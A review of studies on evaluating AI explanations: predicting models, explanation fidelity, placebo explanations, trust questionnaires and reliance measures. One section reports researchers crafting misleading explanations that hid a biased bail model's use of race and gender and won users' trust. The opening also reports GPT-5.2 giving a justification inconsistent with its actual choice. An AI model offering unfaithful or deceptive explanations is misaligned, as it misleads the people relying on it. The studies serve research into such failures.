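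Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve a car, killing four men and sparing four women, and justified the choice by a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

### Predicting an AI and deciding with one

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared predicting an AI with using one, in two online experiments with the same 24 pictures of food. For each plate, the question was whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time and gave two kinds of explanation. Example-based explanations showed four other plates that the AI supposedly considered similar. Rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients it supposedly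 recognised, and people had to apply what they knew about those foods. A faulty list might include avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. In the decision experiment, 102 people judged the plates themselves. Eighteen of them had no AI, 19 saw only its recommendations, and 65 saw its recommendations with explanations. Everyone who received explanations saw each kind for 12 plates.

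| | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Making decisions** | | |
| Trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's output trusted and preferred the examples, while people who made decisions with the AI's help trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. But the decision-makers caught more of the AI's errors with examples. Prediction scores didn't reveal this difference because they were the same for both kinds of explanation. Oddly, the best indicator of which explanation would help decision-makers catch more errors was the preference of the people predicting the AI's output.

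Explanations improved decisions overall. People were right 74% of the time with explanations, 68% with recommendations alone and 46% with no AI. However, accepting every recommendation would have been right 75% of the time.

Buçinca and colleagues think the results differ because the two tasks require different amounts of attention. People avoid mental effort when they can. Someone who has to predict an AI's output has to study its explanations, and participants in that experiment said the ingredient lists took more thought. Someone who only has to make a decision can skip a demanding explanation and accept the recommendation, which would explain why people with ingredient lists followed so much of the bad advice.

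A small follow-up study supports this account. Eleven people did the decision task in person while describing their thoughts aloud, which presumably made them pay more attention to the explanations. Eight preferred the examples, as people in the prediction experiment had. But most were graduate students rather than online workers, so attention wasn't the only difference.

The experiments didn't measure attention directly, and the prediction task may not have required as much of it as Buçinca and colleagues suggest. The true fat content was on the screen, so people could have ignored the explanations and scored about 75% by always predicting that the AI would be right. They actually scored 64%. Hase and Bansal balanced their cases to prevent this strategy from working. Still, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results, so the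 reversal in trust and preference is probably real.

### Is it still worth asking people to predict?

A defender of prediction tests could reply that the tests are meant to be easy, since participants have a reason to study the explanation and no other work to do. If an explanation doesn't help them predict the model under those conditions, it is unlikely to teach a busy fraud analyst how the model works. The tests could therefore catch an unhelpful explanation early and with little effort, even if success on them might not carry over to real decisions.

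This argument is good when the claim is that an explanation helps people understand a model, but less convincing when the claim is that it helps them make decisions. In the food experiments, neither kind of explanation was better for predicting the model's output, but one was better for catching errors. A failure to improve prediction is also weak evidence against an explanation if the test is too imprecise to detect a moderate benefit, as Hase and Bansal's was for most of the methods they tested.

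A tool that fails in one setting may still help in another. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied surprising behavior in language models. One model misdescribed what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two of the code's parameters. An AI predictor estimated whether edits like this would change a model's behavior. Its predictions were no better with any of three tools for reading the model's internal activity than with the conversation alone. Yet similar tools had helped in earlier tests, where an AI investigator had to find a quirk that researchers had trained into a model.

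Many people don't need to predict a model's output because they can see it, as a fraud analyst can see the score on the screen. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that doing well on their test isn't useful in itself, because anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see what happens.

Being able to predict a model's output is more valuable to someone who has to find the model's weaknesses before it goes into use. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues were in a similar position when they designed their experiments. They could see from the model's workings that it would overvalue bathrooms, which led them to the apartment whose price their participants failed to correct.

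## Do explanations with higher fidelity help people more?

Researchers who propose a new explanation method usually show that it has a higher fidelity score than older methods, and hope that it will therefore help people more. This is reasonable, because an explanation that misdescribes a model will probably give people wrong ideas about it. Most tests of this idea have compared existing methods to see whether those with the highest fidelity scores also help people most.

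### Do the methods with the best scores help most?

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the results of the 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with an image classifier's outputs, then predicted its output for seven new pictures. Six groups also saw saliency maps while they studied, with a different method for each group. A seventh group saw maps from a program that picks out eye-catching parts of a picture without using the classifier, and an eighth saw no maps. Nobody saw maps during the tests, so a map couldn't give away the answer.

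The score for each method is a ratio:

utility = accuracy after studying with explanations / accuracy after studying without them

A utility of 1 means the maps made no difference. The table gives the average utility over the three rounds for each of three tasks. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over no maps.

| Maps shown while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
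|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| GradCAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Maps that ignore the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the first task, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. GradCAM's maps made this much easier to discover, and people who had studied them predicted 82% of the classifier's outputs correctly, compared with 62% for people who had studied without them. In the second task, the classifier sorted leaves from two plant families, and several methods helped a little. None helped in the third task, which involved two similar species of fox.

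Colin and colleagues then compared utility with the deletion score and found a weak, if anything negative, relationship. In the two tasks where maps helped, some of the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. These results are a good reason not to choose a method by its deletion score alone, but they are not strong evidence that fidelity is irrelevant. With only six methods in each task, a correlation must reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship.

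*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch in a study of 166 technology graduates, who each saw maps from one of three methods. For each of 12 kinds of object, participants studied three pictures with their maps. They then estimated how often the classifier was right about that kind of object and predicted which of six more pictures it would classify correctly.

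| | GradCAM | Guided Backprop | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about the six pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion score (low is good) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion score (high is good) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |

Guided Backprop came first on four of the study's seven computed scores, including deletion, but people made the best estimates with GradCAM. GradCAM's advantage was small, and the difference from Guided Backprop in the second row was not statistically significant.

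Users may still benefit from fidelity, because Guided Backprop's good scores may overstate its fidelity. It is one of the two methods whose maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers. The insertion score favors GradCAM, as do the users' results, so anyone who had measured fidelity by insertion alone would have concluded that explanations with higher fidelity are more useful.

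Kares and colleagues also checked whether, within each method, people made better estimates from maps with better scores. For LIME, people made better estimates from maps with better deletion scores, but worse estimates from maps with better insertion scores. Everyone judged the same 12 kinds of object, so each result depends on only 12 sets of maps, and a few objects that were hard to judge for an unrelated reason could have produced it.

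### Scores that measure something else

Some evidence that seems to be about fidelity is about other properties of explanations. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people online whether a classifier had labelled pictures correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw either a saliency map or three similar pictures from the training data. For two kinds of map, the researchers correlated people's accuracy on each picture with three common scores for its map. The highest correlation was 0.22, and most were close to zero.

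However, all three scores measure how well the map overlaps with a box that a person drew around the object, so they test plausibility rather than fidelity. The comparison also covered only pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly. It therefore tested whether people accept a correct label more readily when the map fits the object, which has little to do with whether they catch the classifier's mistakes.

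A control group in the same study is more relevant. This group saw maps from a program that highlights the main object in any picture and has no access to the classifier, so the maps had no fidelity to the classifier.

| What people saw besides the label and confidence | Everyday objects | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation, another saliency method | 73.9% | 56.7% |
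| Maps that ignore the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday objects, people shown maps that ignored the classifier did about as well as people shown genuine ones, and on dog breeds they did significantly better than people shown Extremal Perturbation maps. The test may have favored them, because they rejected more labels than others did and two thirds of the labels in the test set were wrong. Still, small differences in fidelity seem unlikely to matter much in a task where people did just as well with maps that had no fidelity.

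Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, studied counterfactuals instead of saliency maps. They had 167 people rate 85 explanations of what would have changed a model's output, such as which features would have made a poisonous mushroom count as edible. They then compared the ratings with seven computed scores. Across all 85 explanations, only one score correlated significantly with the overall rating, and only weakly (0.31). Some relationships reversed between datasets. For example, the score for how unrelated the changed features are to each other correlated negatively with satisfaction for mushrooms but positively for predictions of obesity.

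This is weak evidence about fidelity, because all 85 counterfactuals changed the model's output. In that basic sense they were all true, and most of the scores measured other qualities, such as how many features changed. The study had only 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, so within a dataset it could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. Liedeker and colleagues asked people what they thought of the explanations but didn't test whether the explanations helped them do anything better.

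### Why comparing methods can't isolate fidelity

Even if fidelity were measured perfectly, these comparisons would be hard to interpret because the explanations also look different. GradCAM produces smooth coloured patches, Guided Backprop produces something like a line drawing, and LIME cuts the picture into segments and highlights some of them. If people do better with one method, the cause may be how its explanations look rather than their fidelity.

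In the study by Kares and colleagues, the original picture was plainly visible behind the GradCAM maps, only faintly visible behind the LIME maps, and absent behind the Guided Backprop maps. A copy of the picture appeared above every map, but people with GradCAM could see what was highlighted without looking back and forth. That alone might account for a difference of two or three percentage points.

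Methods also vary in how much they highlight and how noisy their maps look. *Saliency Cards* (2022), a framework for comparing saliency methods, lists these traits separately from how a map responds to changes in the model. Both traits can make a big difference to users. Nguyen and colleagues dropped plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful. In the husky task, Colin and colleagues found that the simplest maps, measured by compressed file size, were the most useful.

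These differences can hide a real benefit or create a false one. If a new method is more faithful but also noisier, the noise may cancel out the benefit of higher fidelity. Comparing methods is still a sensible way to decide which one to give to users, but it can't show whether users would do better if the same explanation were more faithful.

### Changing nothing but the fidelity

Baer and colleagues solved this problem by inventing both the data and the AI. They showed 200 participants curves that rose and fell at random. The researchers had added a peak or a valley to each curve, covering 15% of its length. The invented AI put curves with an added peak in Class A and curves with an added valley in Class B. The random variation also produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed an explanation to know which one determined the class.

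The explanation was a heat map over the curve. At full fidelity, it highlighted the added shape, but people still had to check whether the curve rose or fell there. To reduce fidelity, the researchers slid the highlighted region sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the added shape. The size, colours and smoothness of the highlighting stayed the same.

Each person saw only one level of fidelity. They practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after every guess, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. Random guessing would be right half the time. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI used.

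| Overlap with the true region | People | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 0.237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 0.179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 0.131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 0.125 | 2 |

People with fully correct heat maps predicted the AI's outputs much better than people whose heat maps were 70% or 55% correct, and nothing about the heat maps other than their fidelity could explain the difference.

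### How much worse is slightly worse?

It is harder to say whether a small loss of fidelity matters. An ordinary significance test can find evidence of a drop in accuracy, but if it finds none, the experiment may have been too small. Baer and colleagues therefore added a non-inferiority test, a test of whether the data can rule out a drop large enough to matter. Medical researchers use such tests to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than an existing one. The margin in this study was a drop in accuracy of 0.10, or two extra mistakes in 20 predictions.

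The two test statistics are:

significance test: t = d / SE

non-inferiority test: t = (d + 0.10) / SE

d is the average accuracy at the lower fidelity minus the average at the higher fidelity, so a drop makes it negative. SE is the standard error, which measures how uncertain d is. In this experiment, a value below about −1.66 on the significance test is evidence of a drop. A value above about 1.66 on the non-inferiority test is evidence that any drop is smaller than 0.10. Together they allow four verdicts:

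| | Rules out a drop of 0.10 | Doesn't rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| **Finds a drop** | Small but detectable | Meaningful reduction |
| **Finds no drop** | No meaningful difference | Inconclusive |

For 85% against 100% overlap, d is −0.066 and SE is √(0.179²/51 + 0.237²/51) ≈ 0.042. The significance test gives about −1.6, which just misses the cut-off, and the non-inferiority test gives about 0.8, which is far from its cut-off. The comparison is therefore inconclusive. The 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 0.148 to a rise of 0.017, so a slightly inaccurate explanation might be as good as a perfect one or considerably worse. This result doesn't show that 85% is good enough, since the best single estimate is still a drop of 0.066.

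| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −0.066 | −0.148 to 0.017 | Inconclusive |
| 70% against 100% | −0.146 | −0.222 to −0.070 | Meaningful reduction |
| 55% against 100% | −0.165 | −0.240 to −0.090 | Meaningful reduction |
| 70% against 85% | −0.081 | −0.142 to −0.019 | Meaningful reduction |
| 55% against 70% | −0.019 | −0.070 to 0.032 | No meaningful difference |

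"Meaningful reduction" means only that there was a drop and that it could be as large as the margin of 0.10. The drop between 85% and 70% counts as one, even though the estimated drop is smaller than the margin.

Accuracy fell until overlap reached 70% and then stayed about the same. Baer and colleagues take this as a sign of a threshold, but it is weak evidence for one because accuracy could hardly fall further. At 70% overlap, people were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

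The spread of individual scores is better evidence. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, while many others did little better than chance. When the heat maps were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower fidelity seems to have reduced the number of people who learned to predict well, rather than making everyone slightly worse. We would expect this if an explanation has to reach a certain accuracy before people can learn from it.

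But the experiment doesn't show where that threshold is. Accuracy fell about as much from 100% to 85% as from 85% to 70%, and the experiment tested no levels in between. The threshold could be at 95% or 75%, or accuracy could decline steadily until people are guessing.

### An experiment without a model

This experiment didn't use a real model, which has large advantages. The researchers knew exactly why each curve belonged to its class, so they could set fidelity to a chosen level instead of estimating it with scores that give conflicting results. Participants also couldn't rely on knowledge of the subject, as they can with pictures of dogs.

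The main limitation is that nobody knows where real explanations fall on this scale, because there is no way to convert an overlap percentage into a deletion score. Real explanations may also scatter importance over dozens of irrelevant features or consistently leave out the same important one, which are different errors from highlighting a region slightly to one side of the right one.

The imaginary AI was also always right, so a faithful explanation pointed to the correct answer as well as to the AI's reasoning. With a real model, a faithful explanation sometimes describes a bad reason for a wrong answer. Every participant saw a heat map, so the experiment can't show whether the less accurate ones misled people or just failed to help.

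### Eight explanations on a fraud screen

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used real models and a realistic screen for reviewing risky cases. They tested eight versions of Shapley values, which differ in what replaces a feature treated as unknown, such as zero, the average or a value from another case. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews, some of real card payments. Participants saw the model's score and the details of the case. Except in a control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four most important features with short written reasons. The layout was always the same, which removes most of the differences in appearance that complicate the saliency studies.

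No version reliably improved accuracy. The odds ratios ranged from 0.76 to 1.19, where 1 means no effect. If people are right 70% of the time without an explanation, the best version would raise their accuracy to about 74%, with a margin of error from about 66% to 80%. By the logic of the non-inferiority test, this result is inconclusive because the study couldn't rule out quite a large benefit.

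Explanations did affect people's confidence, with three of the eight versions raising the odds of a higher rating by roughly 50% to 60%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that reviewers could rely on the model too much, although higher confidence isn't direct evidence that they do.

People found the two versions with the best fidelity scores the most confusing of the eight. One replaced unknown features with zero and had the best deletion score. The other compared each case with others whose scores fell in a chosen range and had the best insertion score.

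The researchers also tested whether computed properties of an explanation, including fidelity scores, predicted people's reactions to it. None of the usual quality measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated on a few features, which researchers often assume are easier to understand, were associated with lower confidence. However, the chart always showed four bars, so a more concentrated explanation wasn't shorter, and presumably had one long bar and three short ones.

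Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that standard scores can't replace tests on people. That may well be right, but this test measured only clarity and confidence, so it doesn't directly show that fidelity scores fail to predict the accuracy of people's decisions. A confusing explanation could still lead to a better decision, and lower confidence is an improvement when the reviewer is about to make a mistake.

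### When does fidelity matter to users?

Fidelity seems to matter most when people need to learn something about the model and have few other ways to do so. Baer and colleagues' participants had nothing else on the screen to show them which part of a curve to look at. In the husky task, the classifier was wrong about half of the pictures, so recognising the animal didn't help people predict the classifier's output, and a map that highlighted the snow was valuable. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, by contrast, people could often check the label by looking at the picture. The fraud reviewers had the model's score and the full details of the case, and their accuracy depended far more on how wrong the score was than on which explanation they saw.

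A completely faithful explanation can also leave out what the reader needs. A saliency map shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which features of those parts mattered. If it highlights the ears of both species of fox, people still don't know whether the classifier relies on the ears' size, shape or colour. Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted parts of the two classes looked, and found that maps were less useful when the parts were more alike. The highlighted parts of the foxes were very alike with every method. Similarly, most of Baer and colleagues' participants with perfect heat maps couldn't describe the right pattern, and six of them described only the highlighting, not the curve.

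Large errors in explanations can make users perform worse. Baer and colleagues cite experiments in which people classified birds or architectural styles less accurately when they were given deliberately wrong explanations. A developer should therefore reject a method that fails basic checks of fidelity, such as whether its explanations change when the model is scrambled. But if two methods pass and one has a slightly better deletion score, there is little reason to expect users to do better with it. The developer would probably learn more by testing whether users can understand the explanations and whether the explanations contain anything that users can't already see.

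## Does more trust mean that an explanation was useful?

Many studies ask people how much they trust a model and treat a higher score as a sign that the explanation was useful. This makes sense only if the extra trust is warranted. A fraud analyst who trusts a model more may accept more of its good advice, more of its mistakes, or both.

Trust is an attitude and reliance is what people do, and one can exist without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who might distrust an adviser but decide that the advice is still the best option, or trust the adviser in general but reject one particular recommendation.

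In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about trusting and relying on an AI followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, which means the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Scores tended to be higher among people who made more use of the AI's explanations and lower among those who made more use of the underlying evidence, so the people who express the least trust may be the ones who check most carefully.

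### What the questionnaires measure

One of the best-known questionnaires is the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Hoffman and colleagues published in 2018. It asks people how far they agree with statements such as that an explanation is satisfying or has enough detail. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, report that Hoffman and colleagues checked nine questions with a content validity ratio. The usual formula is:

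content validity ratio = (E − N/2) / (N/2)

N is the number of judges, and E is the number who consider the question essential. If 15 of 20 judges consider it essential, the ratio is 0.5. A high ratio shows that judges think the question belongs in a satisfaction questionnaire, but it can't show that satisfied people understand the model better.

Questionnaires about trust are similar. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to rate four statements from 1 to 7, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." They report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.89, where:

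alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the k answers / variance of their total)

Alpha is 1 when people's answers to all the questions rise and fall together and about 0 when they are unrelated. A high alpha is a good sign, but four rewordings of one bad question would also produce one.

One common trust scale, by Körber, has 19 statements, some of them about the system's engineers or the person's general tendency to trust. An explanation is unlikely to change how trusting someone is in general, so averaging all 19 answers could hide a change in the answers to the other statements.

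Researchers who study explanations often write their own survey questions and never validate them. To develop a validated questionnaire on how predictable a system feels to its users, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, began with 60 candidate statements, reduced them to six with the help of experts and interviews, and tested the result on 200 people. In a further study of 200 people, adding explanations changed how predictable the system felt but not how well people predicted it. When the system was made more random, people predicted it less well but felt that it was just as predictable. Higher scores on the new scale went with better predictions, whereas higher trust went with worse ones. Even a well-validated questionnaire measures a feeling, so researchers need a separate test of whether that feeling is justified.

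### How closely are explanations and trust related?

On average, people trust a system more when it is more explainable, but the relationship is weak. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and estimated a correlation of 0.196, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. Squaring that correlation shows that explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust.

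The narrow interval is for the average correlation across all the studies, and individual studies differ much more. Atf and Lewis estimate that 78% of the variation between results reflects real differences rather than chance. They estimate the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. About 95% of true correlations should then fall within 0.196 ± 1.96 × 0.095, or between roughly 0.01 (almost no relationship between explainability and trust) and 0.38.

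Even the average should be treated with caution. A correlation can come from an experiment that gave explanations to only some participants, or from a survey in which the same people rated a system's explainability and their trust in it. Survey respondents who like the system will probably rate both highly. Atf and Lewis report one pooled figure rather than separate ones for experiments and surveys. They also count 30 of the 90 studies as measuring trust with qualitative methods such as interviews, although they had excluded studies without suitable statistics, and it is hard to see how an interview yields a correlation. They call the result "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, and "weak" is the better description.

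### Winning trust for a biased model

A more precise estimate still wouldn't show whether people were right to trust the systems. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model that people had good reason to distrust, then tried to win their trust with misleading explanations.

The model predicted whether defendants would flee or commit another crime if a judge released them on bail. Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which facts such a model should and shouldn't use. The students objected most to race and gender, and the facts they most wanted it to use were previous time in jail and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the facts the students wanted. They showed 41 of the students either the model's actual rules or one of three explanations, each a simpler set of rules that imitated the model, and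 asked them whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the wanted facts | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

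Fidelity here is the share of defendants for whom the explanation and the model give the same prediction. Rules that never mention race can have high fidelity if they use other facts closely related to race, such as where someone lives. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that such an explanation can even have perfect fidelity. In their example, two inputs are always equal. The model uses one and the explanation uses the other, so their predictions always match.

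A deletion test would have shown that the last explanation in the table was misleading. The model did not use missed court dates, so deleting them would not have changed its output. The students couldn't run such a test, and many of them had reasons to trust the model that were sensible given what they saw, but false. A warning that the explanations showed only correlations did not prevent this.

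Each group had only about ten students, but a jump from 9% to 88% is too large to attribute to chance. Because the researchers designed the explanations to mislead, the experiment shows that explanations can lead people to trust a bad model, but it doesn't show how often ordinary explanations do. The researchers also let six other students request different explanations of the same model, for example by race or gender, and only one of them trusted it. This result is encouraging, but the sample is tiny.

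### Placebo explanations

An explanation may win people over without giving any reasons, even false ones. In a 1978 experiment, Langer and colleagues found that people agreed to a small request more readily if it came with a reason, even an empty one. When the request was larger, people paid attention to whether the reason made sense. The AI equivalent of an empty reason is a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains nothing about how the model reached its answer.

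Shymanski and colleagues describe an experiment by Eiband and colleagues (2019) with a system that recommended healthy choices. People rated the system as more trustworthy when it gave real explanations, but empty "placebo" explanations raised their ratings by the same amount. Later results have varied. In one study that Shymanski and colleagues cite, placebos raised trust when people thought the explanations came from a human but not when they thought they came from a machine. In another, meaningful and meaningless heat maps led to different levels of confidence. People sometimes notice that an explanation is empty, but researchers can't assume that they will.

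Shymanski and colleagues ran their own experiment to see whether people would be more satisfied with explanations that teach them something than with placebos. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for someone to start claiming Social Security, the American state pension. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. One group received no explanations. Another received placebos, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The third received real reasons, for example that a person with a long lifespan should claim later to get larger monthly payments. Everyone then took a test without explanations.

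In the test, people who had read real reasons were wrong by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for the placebo group and 2.87 for the group with no explanations. The advantage over placebos was statistically significant. The advantage over no explanations was significant for the bonus people earned but not for the average error. The two groups with explanations differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale of satisfaction with the AI.

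This is good evidence that satisfaction scores can miss a real difference between explanations, but the comparison has some weaknesses. The satisfaction score averaged ratings of three statements, two of which were about enjoying the AI rather than the quality of its explanations. When people rated how much the explanations had helped them, the groups did not differ significantly, but they were not shown to be equivalent either. People also answered the questionnaire after a test in which they saw their errors. Those who had done well rated the practice and the explanations more highly, perhaps because they credited both for their performance.

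### Trusting less and relying more

Explanations can also lower trust in a good system. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) recruited 327 people and analysed answers from the 286 who finished properly. Each person judged whether 15 tweets were offensive, then judged them again with the help of one of three systems, which were right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The system either gave no explanation, highlighted four words that had influenced its decision, or highlighted words at random.

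The researchers measured trust with Körber's 19 statements. They also measured behavior, by calculating how often people switched to the system's label when their own was correct and the system's was wrong.

| | No explanation | Random words | Influential words |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average trust score** | | | |
| 97% accurate | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% accurate | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% accurate | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
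| **Followed the system into error** | | | |
| 97% accurate | 6% | 17% | 36% |
| 76% accurate | 11% | 13% | 12% |
| 3% accurate | 9% | 7% | 7% |

For the most accurate system, both kinds of explanation lowered the trust that people reported in a questionnaire. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expected the system to reason as they do, and that the highlighted words disappointed them. People who saw the influential words reported less trust than people who saw no explanation, but they followed the system's mistakes far more often.

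The evidence about behavior is weaker than the evidence that stated trust fell. A system with 97% accuracy makes about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each person had about one chance to follow the system when it was wrong. With some 30 people in each group, 36% is about 11 people and 6% is about two. Papenmeier and colleagues describe this measure as ambiguous and highly variable, and the pattern doesn't appear with the other two systems.

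### Measuring reliance

Researchers can avoid these problems by recording what people do with the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found a confusing variety of measures of this behavior. The simplest are agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's, and switching, the share of answers that people change after seeing its advice. Neither takes into account whether the AI was right, but measures of overreliance (following wrong advice) and underreliance (rejecting correct advice) do.

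Schemmer and colleagues point out that people often agree with an AI because they had already reached the same answer. They therefore look only at cases where the person and the AI disagree at first, and calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = times people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one / times they were wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times people kept a right answer despite the AI's wrong one / times they were right at first and the AI was wrong

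The first rate is how often people adopt good advice when they need it, and the second is how often they resist bad advice that could mislead them.

Suppose someone makes 100 yes-or-no decisions. Alone, the person is right in 70 and the AI in 80. Both are right in 56, only the AI in 24, only the person in 14, and neither in 6. The person never changes an answer that the AI agrees with. Without explanations, the person adopts the AI's answer in 12 of the 24 cases where only the AI is right, and keeps their own answer in 10 of the 14 where only they are right. With explanations, these numbers become 18 and 4.

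| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 78 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Switching | 16 of 100 | 28 of 100 |
| Overreliance | 10 of 20 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Underreliance | 12 of 80 (15%) | 6 of 80 (7.5%) |
| Relative AI reliance | 12 of 24 (50%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 10 of 14 (71%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Correct final answers | 78 of 100 | 78 of 100 |

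A researcher who measured only agreement would report that explanations had greatly increased acceptance of the AI, and one who measured only underreliance would report that they had halved it. Both would be right, but the person still makes exactly as many mistakes. The six extra cases of good advice adopted cancel out the six extra cases of bad advice followed. The calculation is:

correct answers = 56 + 24 × relative AI reliance + 14 × relative self-reliance

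If explanations had raised the first rate to 75% and left the second at 71%, the person would have got 84 right, more than the 70 the person got alone or the 80 the AI got alone. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only when it achieves this kind of improvement, called complementary performance.

The overreliance figures include the six cases where the person and the AI were both wrong from the start. The AI's advice didn't cause those mistakes, though it didn't correct them either. Schemmer and colleagues' rates leave these cases out, but researchers can only calculate the rates if people answer before they see any advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review. The rates could be different in real work, because a fraud analyst normally sees the score straight away, and someone who has already committed to an answer may be more reluctant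 to change it.

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and half also saw LIME's highlighting of the words behind it. The explanations raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%. The change in relative self-reliance, from 71.9% to 69.5%, was not statistically significant. Average trust was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the effect.

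Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people didn't simply follow the AI more often. They may be right, but the improvement only just reached statistical significance, and the data don't rule out a fall of up to about ten percentage points in relative self-reliance. The researchers also chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them, although it was normally 86% accurate. In ordinary use, more of the AI's advice would be right, so people would have less need to resist it.

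Other explanations have helped in one way and hurt in the other, as in the worked example. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people adopted good advice more often when explanations included examples than when they only listed features. But people who saw examples were worse at resisting bad advice than people who saw no explanation. Their relative self-reliance was lower by somewhere between 1 and 25 percentage points, so it is fairly clear that examples reduced it, but not by how much.

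### When do explanations reduce overreliance?

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a plausible account of why results differ. People weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the effort of doing the task themselves and the ease of accepting the AI's answer. They have little reason to check an explanation if that is as hard as doing the task, but checking is worth the effort when the task is hard and the explanation makes a mistake easy to see. The paper presents evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance under such conditions, even when nothing forces people to think about the explanations.

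A fraud analyst can check the claim that a customer tried four cards by glancing at the payment history, but can't easily check a list of forty SHAP values. People are also more careful when the stakes are higher. Raees and Papangelis note that people take more care when writing an email to their boss than when judging the mood of a tweet.

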